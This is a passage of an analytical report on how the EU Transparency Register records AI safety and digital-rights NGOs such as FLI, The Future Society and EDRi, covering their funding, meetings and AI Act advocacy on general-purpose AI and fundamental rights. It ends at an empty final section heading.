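# AI safety and digital-rights groups in the EU Transparency Register: their entries, their AI Act advocacy and their money

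## What the Transparency Register records about non-profits

The EU Transparency Register is a public database of organisations and individuals who try to influence EU law and policy. Companies, trade associations, consultancies, think tanks and charities write their own entries, describing their aims, the EU laws they are trying to shape, the staff they assign to that work and some of their finances. In *Who really has the EU’s ear?*, written for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, Kergueno (2026) counted 17,269 registrants in late April 2026. Companies and business associations made up 47% of them and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) 27%.

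Several of these NGOs lobbied on the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and The Future Society are American AI safety groups, whose main concern is severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. FLI campaigns against catastrophic risks from powerful technologies, above all advanced AI, while The Future Society develops and promotes rules and institutions for governing AI. European Digital Rights (EDRi) and Access Now are digital-rights groups, which defend privacy, equality and other fundamental rights against harmful uses of technology. EDRi is a Brussels-based network of organisations, and Access Now is an international organisation that works worldwide.

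The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position in December 2022, and Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. The three institutions reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI), which can do many different tasks and includes the models behind ChatGPT, began to apply in August 2025. The Commission can enforce them from August 2026.

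### Who has to register

The European Parliament and European Commission set up the register in 2011. The Council of the EU became a full partner under the three institutions' *Interinstitutional Agreement on a mandatory transparency register* (2021), which took effect on 1 July 2021. The institutions' secretaries-general oversee the register, and a joint Secretariat of staff from all three handles applications and checks.

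No law obliges lobbyists to register, despite the word "mandatory" in the agreement's title. Instead, the institutions reserve certain kinds of access for registered lobbyists, a principle they call conditionality, and each institution sets its own conditions. Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel (2025) list the conditions as of November 2025 in *Transparency in European Public Affairs*. At the Commission, commissioners, the members of their private offices (cabinets) and all staff in management posts may meet only registered lobbyists. Parliament requires registration for an access pass, speaking at or co-hosting events on its premises, taking part in its cross-party intergroups and, since May 2025, meeting its managers. The Council requires it for meetings with its most senior officials, thematic briefings and speaking slots at its public events.

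Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) may meet unregistered lobbyists, though Parliament recommends that they meet only registered ones. An NGO that only writes to MEPs, answers public consultations and publishes open letters could therefore stay off the register without breaking a rule, but it would have to register before meeting a commissioner's adviser.

Under the Transparency Register's *Guidelines*, registrants are responsible for the accuracy of their entries and must update them every year. The Secretariat checks each new application before publishing it and re-examines some existing entries. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, reported in 2024 that the equivalent of ten full-time staff had looked after more than 12,000 entries in 2022. It found duplicate registrations, inconsistent financial data and empty mandatory fields. The register has grown a good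 deal since then. Kergueno counted 4,112 new registrants in 2025 alone, and new applications seem to have left the Secretariat less time to check existing entries. Navarro and colleagues reported 4,441 checks on existing registrations in 2024 but only a little over 1,800 in 2025 up to mid-November. Checks of new applications rose from 3,536 to more than 6,000.

An organisation that files a misleading entry risks removal and, in serious cases, a ban of up to two years on registering again. It cannot be fined, because the agreement is not legislation. Germany, whose lobby register is based on a statute, can impose fines of up to €50,000. The European Court of Auditors found that about 990 registrants a year lost their entries between 2019 and 2022, nearly all of them after a quality check or a missed update. Only six removals followed a complaint and an investigation. The Secretariat removed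 14% of the registrants it checked in 2022, so the Green MEP Daniel Freund slightly overstates the problem in *From Big Tech to Big Pharma* (2026) when he maintains that data quality depends entirely on what registrants choose to disclose. But such checks catch gaps and contradictions more readily than wrong numbers that look plausible.

### What an entry contains

The register's official website shows an organisation's current entry. The most convenient source for older versions is LobbyFacts, which archives dated copies. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl run the site. Both campaign against corporate lobbying, so they are hardly neutral, but LobbyFacts takes its data from the register's own daily files. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society*, a copy of that group's entry of 23 September 2024, is a fair example of what an AI group files.

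An entry lists the organisation's contact details, then its goals in at most 1,000 characters, then the EU files it has targeted. Under the guidelines, registrants should give the titles of particular proposals rather than broad areas such as "climate". The Future Society named the AI Act, the proposed AI Liability Directive and the consultation on the Code of Practice, which sets out how GPAI providers can show that they comply with the Act. It added "Other AI-related files upon request from policymakers". Registrants need not state a position on any of these files, so a reader who wants to know what changes a group sought to the AI Act has to look in position papers and letters.

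Registrants then declare how many people work on influencing EU policy and how much of their time they spend on it. They assign each person 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of a full-time job, and the register converts the total into full-time equivalents (FTE). The Future Society declared one person at 75%, two at 50% and one at 25%, which makes 2 FTE. The count includes interns, volunteers and consultants as well as employees.

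These figures are good-faith estimates. The 2021 agreement covers research and position papers as well as meetings when the aim is to influence the EU institutions, and two organisations doing identical work could count different parts of it. The Future Society included time spent on research and interviews. The form also does not divide the FTE figure among laws. This hardly matters for The Future Society, because all its listed files concerned AI, but EDRi and Access Now each report one figure that also covers their work on surveillance, online platforms and data protection.

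An entry also lists the people who hold passes to Parliament, which issues between 6,000 and 7,000 a year. The register adds these names automatically, so they depend less on the registrant's diligence than the staff figures do. A pass lets its holder enter the building but isn't evidence of any particular conversation, and a group without one can still meet MEPs. The Future Society had no passes in September 2024.

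### Budgets, funders and lobbying costs

Until 2021, every registrant had to estimate its annual lobbying costs. The new agreement split registrants by the kind of interest they represent, and self-declared non-commercial organisations no longer have to state a lobbying budget. LobbyFacts dates this change to 20 September 2021. Existing registrants had until 30 April 2022 to switch to the new form, so some entries from that winter use the old form and others the new.

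| | Non-commercial organisation | Company or trade association |
|---|---|---|
| Staff working on EU policy | Headcount and FTE | Headcount and FTE |
| Annual lobbying costs | Not required | An estimate, in one of 33 bands |
| Total budget | Exact figure in euros | Not required |
| Funders | Name and amount for each contribution above both 10% of the budget and €10,000 | Not required |
| EU grants towards operating costs | Amount and source | Amount and source |

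The total budget means all of an organisation's money, whatever its purpose. An international NGO is supposed to register once for all its branches, so its figure may include work on other continents unrelated to the EU. A company's figure covers only its EU lobbying: salaries, a share of the rent, campaigns, consultants and part of its trade association fees. The bands for these costs widen as the sums grow, from €10,000–24,999 near the bottom to €9,000,000–9,999,999, with an open band above that. Adding up the bands can also count the same money twice, because a company and the trade association it pays fees to may both declare it. The guidelines allow this to avoid understating the totals.

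Comparing an NGO's budget with a company's lobbying costs is therefore a mistake. ALTER-EU, a coalition that campaigns for stricter lobbying rules, warned when the new form came in that large NGOs would look about as strong as big companies to inexperienced readers. It also called the funding rule unfair, because a trade association need not name a member that pays more than a tenth of its budget. The coalition wanted every registrant to declare both lobbying costs and main funders. Although FTE figures are imprecise, they are the better basis for comparing an NGO with a company, because both fill in that field under the same instructions.

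The funding rule gives outsiders information about non-profits that they do not get about industry, but it leaves some donors unnamed. A donor is named only if the gift meets both thresholds. In the guidelines' example, an organisation with a budget of €1 million need not declare a gift of €15,000, while one with a budget of €100,000 must. Larger organisations can therefore receive larger gifts without naming the donor, and one with a budget of €5 million could receive €500,000 this way. The rule also covers only the immediate contributor, so money that reaches a group through an intermediary, such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in The Future Society's entry, appears under the intermediary's name.

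Organisations also choose their own category. Under the guidelines, they should choose by principal activity, not legal form, and a body that represents profit-making members counts as commercial even if it is a non-profit. In October 2022, however, the European Court of Auditors found that 1,207 of the 3,529 registrants in the NGO category had declared that they represented their own or their members' interests, and so avoided disclosing their funders. The Future Society chose the non-commercial option, so its donors are on record.

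None of this changed in 2025 or 2026. The 2021 agreement was due for review by 2 July 2025, and the Commission had told ALTER-EU to wait for that review. An inter-institutional working group discussed revisions. Its papers, which the Register's *Documents* page dates to 3 November 2025, list measures to consider "in the event of a review", which does not suggest that a decision to hold one had been made. In July 2026 the Register still published separate forms for commercial and non-commercial registrants.

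Two recent initiatives concern lobbying but do not change these fields. Giufrè (2026), in *Last week, the EPP did it again*, reported for the campaign group The Good Lobby that a working group of MEPs proposed on 24 November 2026 to bar NGOs from spending EU funds on advocacy. The proposal will not go to a plenary vote. On 2 December, the Council of the EU set out its negotiating position on a separate directive about lobbying on behalf of non-EU countries in *Transparency of interest representation* (2026).

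### What the meeting lists leave out

The register imports its list of Commission meetings from the Commission's web pages. For the years in which the institutions wrote the AI Act, the list covers only meetings with commissioners, members of their cabinets and directors-general. Lower-ranking directors and heads of unit do much of the detailed drafting of EU laws, but their meetings with lobbyists were not published in those years.

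Some contacts are left off the lists whatever the official's rank. Emails and chance encounters do not count as meetings, and one-to-one phone calls did not count under the Commission's definition at the time of the audit. The 2021 agreement also exempts replies to direct and specific requests for facts, data or expertise. That exemption could matter a lot for AI policy, because officials often need technical help and the people who can give it may also have a view on the law.

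The lists can also count a meeting twice. The September 2024 copy of The Future Society's entry has seven meetings, but the real number is probably six, because two of them have the same date, subject and official and differ only in the description of the portfolio. LobbyFacts has warned of such duplicates, which seem to arise when the Commission edits a record after publishing it.

Coverage of Parliament and the Council is thinner. Until November 2023, five months after Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act, only the MEPs steering a file (committee chairs, rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs) had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. All MEPs and their assistants must now publish scheduled meetings, but Kergueno found that only slightly more than half use organisations' official names from the register, which makes it difficult to count all of any one group's meetings. Member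 states' ambassadors and deputy ambassadors in Brussels undertook to publish meetings with lobbyists only while their country holds the Council presidency and in the six months before. The register does not record lobbying in national capitals.

*Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024), adopted on 4 December 2024, closed part of the gap and made 2025 the first full year of wider publication. All Commission staff with management functions must now meet only registered lobbyists and publish those meetings, with minutes, within two weeks. The earlier duty applied to about 400 people, according to The Good Lobby's *The European Commission increases transparency*, and the change added some 1,100. Kergueno (2025), in *New data, more corporate access?*, found 5,813 meetings in the first four months or so of the new Commission, against 2,183 in a similar period of the previous one, counting a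 meeting once for each organisation that attended. Much of that rise reflects wider disclosure rather than more lobbying, so a group with many more published meetings in 2025 may not have lobbied more than before. The wider rule came too late for the AI Act's passage into law, but it covers most of the drafting of the Code of Practice.

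## The Future of Life Institute and the campaign to cover general-purpose AI

FLI joined the Transparency Register on 24 June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, and received the number 787064543128-10. A copy of its entry from 8 May 2025 lists six people (3.25 full-time equivalents) and seven high-level meetings. In the space for additional information, FLI volunteered that it spent €446,619 on EU advocacy in 2024, including staff salaries and payments to Dentons Global Advisors, a public affairs consultancy.

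Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend* (2026) quotes this statement but is a slightly unreliable guide to the entry. Its headline changes the euros to dollars. Its profile of FLI listed five people, 2.5 FTE and three Parliament passes, whereas an automated check in March 2026 found six people, 3.25 FTE and no passes. FLI may simply have updated its entry in between.

FLI spent $4.4 million on its activities in 2022, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report*, and 10% of that, about $440,000, went on staff for EU advocacy. That was twice the share that went on staff for US advocacy. FLI's 2024 figure for the EU comes to roughly $480,000 at that year's average exchange rate but, unlike the 2022 figure, includes a consultancy. Spending on FLI's policy work as a whole grew much faster, from $2.2 million in 2023, according to the *2023 Annual Report*,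 to $5.3 million in 2024, according to the *2024 Annual Report*. The EU therefore accounted for about 9% of policy spending in 2024. Neither of the later reports has a separate EU figure, so they don't show how much FLI spent on EU advocacy in 2023, the year of the final negotiations on the Act.

### The gap in the 2021 proposal

The Commission's proposal regulated AI systems largely by their intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider specifies. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) pointed out that this purpose influenced whether a system counted as high-risk. (Claire Boine was on FLI's policy staff in 2022.) Providers of high-risk systems would have to manage risks, check their training data, write technical documentation and put the system through an assessment before selling it. A program for ranking job applicants was high-risk because recruitment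 was on the proposal's list of sensitive uses. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could rank applicants too, but it had no single purpose that would put it on the list, since it could also translate, write advertisements and answer questions.

The duties would therefore fall on whichever company turned the model into a high-risk product. FLI's favourite example of the problem was GPT-3's tendency to associate Muslims with violence. If a newspaper used such a model to draft articles, a publisher used it to write teaching materials and a software firm used it to sort job applications, only the software firm would clearly be making a high-risk product. It would have to answer for training data it had never seen and a model it probably could not retrain. It might filter out the worst results, but this would not help the newspaper's readers or the publisher's pupils. The model's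 developer could reduce the bias in all three products by changing the model itself.

The argument is weaker for faults that arise only in a particular use, because a developer can't test its model in every hospital or recruitment office. FLI accepted that developers would not foresee every use, and wanted them to share responsibility with downstream companies.

### FLI's draft articles

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) drafted four articles of legal text to close the gap. It published them in March 2022 in the paper *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* and repeated them in May in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*.

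Article 3 defined a general-purpose AI system as one that can perform "generally applicable functions", such as translation or image recognition, and can have "multiple intended and unintended purposes". FLI gave the example of a system that recognises skin cancer, which has one intended purpose. If it also finds potholes in photographs of roads, it has two. A general-purpose system has many more, plus uses that nobody planned. A provider could not have escaped the definition by describing its product narrowly, because the definition depended on what the system could do.

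Article 4a would have required providers to comply in full with the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but with the other high-risk requirements only "to the fullest extent possible", a loose phrase that companies would surely have argued over. Providers would also have had to assess foreseeable misuse, give users safety information, keep looking for new risks and enter their systems in an EU database.

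Under Article 4b, a notified body would have to assess each system before its release. Notified bodies are independent organisations that member states authorise to check products against EU rules. The body would examine the provider's quality management and technical documentation. This demand was stricter than the Commission's proposal, which allowed most providers of high-risk systems to assess themselves.

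Under Article 4c, the original developer would count as a provider, as would a company that sold the system under its own name, changed its purpose or substantially modified it. FLI wanted several companies to be able to hold provider duties at once. Its drafting was less clear on this than its explanation. The text made the developer the provider "unless the Article 28 conditions apply", which a lawyer could read as releasing the developer once another company became a provider.

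In these papers, FLI cited bias, extremist content, leaks of personal data and a chatbot that told a person to commit suicide, reasons that had little to do with catastrophe. It also made an economic case, much of which it credited to ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI. It argued that if the Act exempted the developers, almost all of them large American or Chinese companies, small European firms would have to do compliance work that might be technically impossible for them.

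### From exclusion to inclusion

FLI had begun the campaign with the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, dated 4 August 2021. The *Literature note on Future of Life*, a summary of that paper, lists three main recommendations: account for AI's full and future risks, strengthen the protection of fundamental rights and boost European innovation. The position paper already included the GPT-3 example.

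The Council at first moved towards an explicit exemption for general-purpose AI, where the Commission's proposal had left a gap. Slovenia held the Council presidency in the second half of 2021 and was responsible for drafting compromises. According to the Council of the EU, eighteen member states sent in written comments. The presidency used these and the Council's discussions to draft a partial compromise, which included a new Article 52a. Selling or using a general-purpose system would not in itself bring any duties under the Act, but anyone who used it for a regulated purpose would become the provider. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the reasoning that such systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose".

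France took over the presidency in January 2022. On 13 May it deleted Article 52a and proposed Articles 4a to 4c in its place. Its text, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), would have required providers of general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses to meet the requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, information for users, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They would also have had to monitor their systems after sale and help the companies that built on them to comply. France argued that the change would share responsibility more fairly along the chain from developer to user, which was also ALLAI's and FLI's argument.

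The French text also differed greatly from FLI's draft in other ways. Providers would assess their own compliance, without a notified body, and small and medium-sized companies were exempt. The French Article 4c had the same number as FLI's but contained an opt-out, under which the duties would not apply if the provider's instructions explicitly ruled out high-risk uses. The provider had to rule out those uses in good faith and could not rely on the opt-out if it had sufficient reason to expect misuse.

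In June, *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022) still criticized the Slovenian version for placing all the responsibility on users. Kris Shrishak worked for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Risto Uuk for FLI. They may not have seen the French document by then, because its circulation was restricted.

Parliament took longer to act. The draft report from its two lead committees had no amendments on general-purpose AI, as Open Future's *IMCO-LIBE draft report* records. But the legal affairs committee's opinion, which the German conservative MEP Axel Voss steered, brought general-purpose systems into the Act in September 2022 with a limited set of duties, according to Open Future's *JURI opinion includes GPAI but exempts open source AI systems* (2022). In the Council, the Czech presidency weakened the French approach by leaving the Commission to define the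 duties later in implementing acts instead of setting them in the Act. Governments kept this unchanged in the position they adopted in December, as Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act* notes.

Between the Czech draft and that vote, FLI and digital-rights groups signed the *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022), a letter to MEPs dated 25 October. The ten signatories included EDRi, Access Now, The Future Society, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Bits of Freedom, Electronic Frontier Norway, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, Homo Digitalis and Panoptykon. They asked for providers to meet all the high-risk requirements, whereas FLI's draft had required this only to "the fullest extent possible". Companies using the models would remain responsible for human oversight and for testing in their own high-risk applications.

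FLI's influence is visible in the letter, which cites a paper by FLI staff for its definition of general-purpose AI. But the letter's arguments concern bias, manipulation, self-harm and privacy, which a digital-rights group could raise without any interest in catastrophic risk. It also leaves out third-party assessment, the most demanding part of FLI's programme.

OpenAI released ChatGPT five weeks later. That made it easier to explain to politicians why it mattered whether a chatbot maker had duties under the Act, and more groups pressed the question. In April 2023, researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and elsewhere published a policy brief with more than 50 signatories. AI Now Institute's *GPAI Is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act* summarises the case. The researchers wanted duties to apply during development,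 and they didn't want companies to be able to avoid them with "a standard legal disclaimer". They warned that narrow evaluation methods could turn scrutiny into a box-ticking exercise. FLI had more faith in outside audits, including tests against benchmarks.

Article 28b of Parliament's June 2023 position set duties for "foundation models", large models that other companies adapt to many tasks. FLI responded in July with proposals for the final negotiations. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) supported these duties but argued that they should cover all general-purpose systems, because a provider might otherwise stop European firms from building on its model to stay out of the stricter category. It asked negotiators to delete the opt-out, which it called an "unacceptable loophole", and repeated the demand for a notified body.

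The institute also made a new demand for "know-your-customer" checks like those used in banking. A provider would ask business customers how they planned to use its system, check periodically that they were keeping to those plans, and restrict or withdraw access if it found a risk. By now the group was also writing openly about chemical, biological and cyber weapons, and it cited ChatGPT's record growth as a reason to put the rules in the Act itself instead of leaving them to the Commission.

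### What FLI got

When the final talks began in December 2023, both the Council of the EU and Parliament had accepted that developers should have some duties. In a note, the Council set its Article 4b beside Parliament's Article 28b and offered a compromise. The final Act sets two levels of duties for general-purpose AI models, as distinct from the systems that companies build with them. The heavier level applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

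| What FLI asked for | Final Act (2024) and Code of Practice (2025) |
|---|---|
| Coverage by default, whatever the stated purpose | Granted for models. The duties do not depend on a high-risk use |
| Duties close to those for high-risk systems | Partly granted. All providers have documentation and copyright duties, with some exemptions for open-source models. Only providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity |
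| Assessment by a notified body before release | Not in the Act. The Code provides for outside evaluators of systemic-risk models, with exceptions |
| No opt-out through a disclaimer | Granted for models. A provider of another kind of AI system can still use a disclaimer to avoid helping a company that turns it into a high-risk one |
| Know-your-customer checks | No general duty |
| An independent EU agency | An AI Office inside the Commission |

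FLI won the argument for covering general-purpose AI but lost most of the argument about outside control. The change in scope was substantial. The study *Technology neutrality as a way to future-proof regulation* concluded that the Act's specific provisions, including those on general-purpose models, significantly improved its ability to keep up with technology.

FLI again called for outside oversight while experts were drafting the Code of Practice. The clearest record of this is in the German Bundestag's Lobbyregister, which, unlike the EU register, describes the change a group is seeking. In its June 2025 entry, FLI wrote that the Code should require checks by qualified and independent third parties.

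The final Code came out in July. Covington's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is relevant only to providers of systemic-risk models, and any provider may show compliance by other means. Companies that sign the safety chapter commit to using independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process or they have searched for qualified evaluators without success. This partly meets FLI's demand, but evaluators under the Code test models and, unlike a notified body, cannot refuse them a certificate.

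WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, welcomed the provisions for external testing in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* but regretted the lack of a stronger requirement for third-party evaluation. Voss and several other MEPs alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute changes to the code that cut public transparency and weakened the rules on risk assessment, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI Code of Practice*.

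### How much FLI caused

In its 2022 report, FLI wrote that it was proud of its "instrumental role" in getting general-purpose AI into the Act. It supported this with a chronology: FLI made recommendations in August 2021, Slovenia excluded the systems anyway, FLI kept educating policymakers, and France changed course in May 2022. These dates are right, but FLI then wrote, incorrectly, that Parliament passed the Act in June 2023 with the French provisions included. Parliament only adopted its negotiating position that month, and that position had its own article on foundation models.

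The best evidence of FLI's influence is the timing. France acted more than six months before ChatGPT appeared, when few politicians had reason to think about language models. By then FLI had been working on general-purpose AI in the Act for nine months, and it had published draft articles two months earlier. It also had ways of reaching policymakers that an FTE figure doesn't measure. Its president, Max Tegmark, testified on the subject at a hearing in Parliament in 2022, and the group ran a widely used website on the AI Act with a fortnightly newsletter. According to a summary by NEWS.am, a Politico profile reported that most people agreed FLI had been effective in Brussels.

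A comparison of the drafts, though, suggests that FLI did not help write the French text. FLI's definition and the French one share a list of examples, from image and speech recognition to question answering and translation, but FLI and France could both have taken it from the Slovenian text of November 2021, which has the same list. The French version covers what the provider intends and leaves out the reference to unintended purposes that FLI had added. France also rejected the notified body and added an opt-out that FLI spent the next year trying to remove. FLI's May 2022 paper shows that it knew the presidency was thinking of moving the provision to Article 4a, but gives no sign that it knew what the new article would contain.

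FLI was not alone either. ALLAI made the case about the burden on small companies before FLI published its draft articles, and FLI acknowledged that Voss's first draft opinion contained a version of its recommendation. Mozilla and AI Now intervened too late to explain the French decision, but they helped keep the subject under discussion. Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU Can Take On General Purpose AI*, apparently from the months before ChatGPT, already describes the question as "hotly debated".

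FLI probably helped put general-purpose AI on the Council's agenda early, and on this record it was more persistent than anyone else. Calling FLI "instrumental" is harder to defend if it means that the Act would otherwise have left these models out, because after ChatGPT, Parliament would very likely have demanded rules for them in 2023 whatever the Council's text contained. Without the French articles, though, the two institutions would have started negotiating from a Council text that exempted the developers.

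The Transparency Register can't settle the matter, because its meeting list covers the Commission and the decisive change took place in the Council. Better evidence would be the comments that member states sent to the French presidency in early 2022, and any correspondence between FLI and the officials who drafted Articles 4a to 4c.

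## The Future Society, EDRi and Access Now

The Future Society (registration number 473310732515-30) has been on the register since 11 September 2018, more than two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The copy of its entry that LobbyFacts saved on 23 September 2024 lists four people, who together make up 2 full-time equivalents: its executive director, its head of European AI governance and two less senior colleagues. The group gave the same Boston address for its head office and its EU office.

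Its budget for 2023 was €1,990,992, and nearly all of it came from five donors.

| Donor | Contribution in 2023 | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| DALHAP Investments Limited | €750,000 | 37.7% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | €377,000 | 18.9% |
| Future of Life Institute | €365,000 | 18.3% |
| Laidir Foundation | €274,000 | 13.8% |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | €155,000 | 7.8% |
| Total | €1,921,000 | 96.5% |

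The Future Society named McGovern as a donor, although the register's rules did not require this for a grant below a tenth of the budget. The group also wrote in its entry that sponsors of its annual conference, the Athens Roundtable, together provide 10 to 12.5% of its yearly revenue, but the five donors in the table leave only 3.5% for everyone else. Some of the five may also sponsor the conference, or the percentage may describe a different year.

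FLI gave The Future Society €365,000, and both groups lobbied on the AI Act, so officials who heard from both in 2023 were hearing from a funder and its grantee. But the entry does not give the purpose of the grant, and the budget covers The Future Society's work everywhere, so FLI may have been paying for something unrelated to the EU.

The list has seven entries for six meetings, because the meeting of 24 August 2022 on strategic foresight appears twice. The other five meetings were about the AI Act. Three were with advisers to Commissioners Věra Jourová and Thierry Breton between 6 October and 30 November 2023, in the last weeks before the political deal. The remaining two, in March and June 2024, were about implementing the Act, including setting up the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models. Werner Stengg, listed first as an adviser to Jourová and later to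 Margrethe Vestager, attended four of the five. This is good access for an organisation with the equivalent of two full-time EU staff.

It is less clear what The Future Society asked for in those meetings. It reported publishing memos on general-purpose AI, the AI Office, Europe's capacity to benchmark AI systems, and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised schemes for trying out new systems. But entries in the EU register do not state positions, so this one can't show whether The Future Society wanted the two levels of duties for general-purpose AI that the Act now contains, or how strong it thought the AI Office should be.

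### EDRi's money, and Access Now's missing entry

EDRi registered in January 2011 under number 16311905144-06. The copy of its entry in LobbyFacts' *European Digital Rights (EDRi)* gives figures for 2020. EDRi declared lobbying costs of €300,000 to €399,999, six people (5.5 full-time equivalents) and three passes to Parliament, and the page records 22 meetings with the Commission. These figures predate the AI Act proposal, and the files EDRi listed at the time concerned privacy, copyright, telecoms and terrorism, not AI.

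EDRi's own accounts are more recent and much more detailed. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), EDRi's income in 2025 was €2,467,057, 72% of it from foundations. The largest foundation grants came from the Network of European Foundations (€240,000), Aspiration (€225,510), Stiftung Mercator (€192,915), the Ford Foundation (€154,839) and the Adessium Foundation (€140,000). The European AI & Society Fund gave €128,434 and the MacArthur Foundation €126,571. The Open Society Foundations and the Open Society Justice Initiative together gave about €215,000. None of The Future Society's five donors is on EDRi's donor lists for 2024 or 2025.

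A reader relying on the register's funding rule would learn very little of this. If EDRi's 2025 income is taken as its budget, the threshold for naming a donor would be about €247,000, and only one contributor, the company Vodafone Germany, gave more (€250,000).

That donation may also have broken EDRi's own rules on corporate money. EDRi's *Funding* page sets two limits: companies may supply at most 30% of the yearly budget, and no single corporate donation may exceed 7.5% of the previous year's total income. EDRi was well within the first limit in 2025, when companies gave €416,869, or 17% of its income. But EDRi's *Annual Report 2024* puts that year's income at €2,148,620, which makes the limit for a single donation in 2025 about €161,000. Vodafone Germany gave more than one and a half times that. The policy may allow exceptions, or the money may have been meant for several years, but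 the finance chapter of the 2025 report doesn't explain it.

EDRi's corporate funding had been small until then. In 2024 it came to €105,482, with the largest donations from the search engine DuckDuckGo (€46,533) and Apple (€30,000). The donations mean that industry and the groups that oppose it in Brussels are not completely separate, but they don't show that any company influenced EDRi's position on AI.

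EDRi spent €670,410 on advocacy in 2025, out of total spending of about €2.39 million. It ended the year with 19 full-time employees and one part-timer. In April 2026 its policy team had seven people, who also covered spyware, police data, age checks and online platforms, so only part of the advocacy spending went to the AI Act. But these figures cover only the Brussels office. EDRi's members have their own staff and budgets, and about 20 active members and some close allies form the group that coordinates its AI work.

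Access Now is a member of EDRi, so the two are not entirely separate organisations when both sign a letter. A search found no current copy of Access Now's register entry, so this comparison leaves out its declared staff, budget and funders.

### The demands of November 2021

On 30 November 2021, seven months after the Commission's proposal, EDRi, Access Now and seven other groups published a joint statement on what the Act should contain. EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) summarises the statement and lists its roughly 120 signatories, which included Human Rights Watch, FLI and associations of migrants, disabled people and app drivers. Some signatories wanted more than this baseline.

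The Commission had treated the AI Act mainly as product safety law, with most duties falling on the provider. The statement focused on deployers, the organisations that use AI on people, such as police forces, welfare offices and employers. A provider can test a fraud-detection system thoroughly without knowing that a city will run it only in poor districts. The rights groups therefore wanted deployers to examine the likely effects before using a system, and wanted the people affected to be able to find out about it and object. EDRi's Sarah Chander told Computer Weekly that the minimum was bans on biometric identification in public and on predictive policing, impact assessments by deployers, and redress for people who are harmed.

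| Demand in 2021 | AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ban remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in public spaces, for everyone | Bans only live use by police, with exceptions for finding victims and missing people, preventing serious threats and locating suspects of serious crimes |
| Ban systems that predict crime | Bans predicting whether a person will offend if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
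| Ban emotion recognition | Bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Ban profiling and risk assessment of migrants | No general ban. Many such systems count as high-risk |
| Make deployers of high-risk systems assess the effects on fundamental rights and publish the result | Requires an assessment from public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers, but not full publication |
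| Make deployers register their use of high-risk systems in a public database | Applies to public authorities. Police, migration and border entries go into a non-public section |
| Give people a right to an explanation and a judicial remedy | Gives a right to complain to a supervisory authority and a right to an explanation of some decisions, but no new right to go to court |
| End the exemption for AI in the EU's large IT databases, many of which hold data on migrants | Replaces the exemption with a long delay: systems in place before August 2027 have until the end of 2030 |

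These measures only partly meet the statement's demands, but they go further than the Commission's proposal of April 2021, which had no rights assessment by deployers, no right to complain and no ban on emotion recognition or crime prediction. In June 2023 Parliament adopted much of the groups' programme, including a ban on live facial recognition in public, with no exceptions for the police. National governments then won back many of the exceptions in the final negotiations.

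The groups generally did best on AI used by employers, schools and welfare offices, and worst on AI used by police forces and border agencies. The public part of the database shows when a public authority uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants, but not when an authority uses one to assess whether an asylum seeker poses a security risk. The Act also doesn't cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

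EDRi recovered some ground after the Act became law. In early 2025 the Commission published 140 pages of guidelines on the prohibited uses. By EDRi's own assessment, they incorporated its recommendations "to a large extent" and resolved some of its main criticisms, including its objection to the blanket exception for national security. Guidelines can narrow how authorities read an exception but can't remove it from the Act, and the EU's courts may read it differently. EDRi still wanted a full ban on biometric mass surveillance and stronger protection for migrants.

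### A smaller part in the Code of Practice

The rights groups were less familiar with the subject of the Code of Practice, because it covers developers of general-purpose models and not police forces or employers, though they had been interested in those developers since at least the October 2022 joint letter. The Future Society's entry describes working groups and plenary sessions, so non-profits had a formal way to take part in the drafting.

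Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, the two organisations behind LobbyFacts, nevertheless found that civil society was sidelined. One would expect campaign groups to be critical, but a seat in a plenary session is worth much less than a separate conversation with the people writing the text, and the complaint fits the allegation by Voss and other MEPs of late changes to the Code. The Transparency Register is a poor test of the complaint because the Commission's wider publication rule covers meetings with its own managers, so a company's meetings with the outside experts drafting the Code would not appear there.

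A more permanent channel was slow to appear. The AI Act provides for an Advisory Forum through which companies, civil society and academics can advise the Commission. EDRi and its allies ran a webinar in 2025 to help other organisations apply for seats. But when the Commission proposed to amend the Act that November, the forum did not yet exist, as ECNL's *AI Omnibus* pointed out. (ECNL, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, is another EDRi member.)

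### The AI Omnibus and the fight over registration

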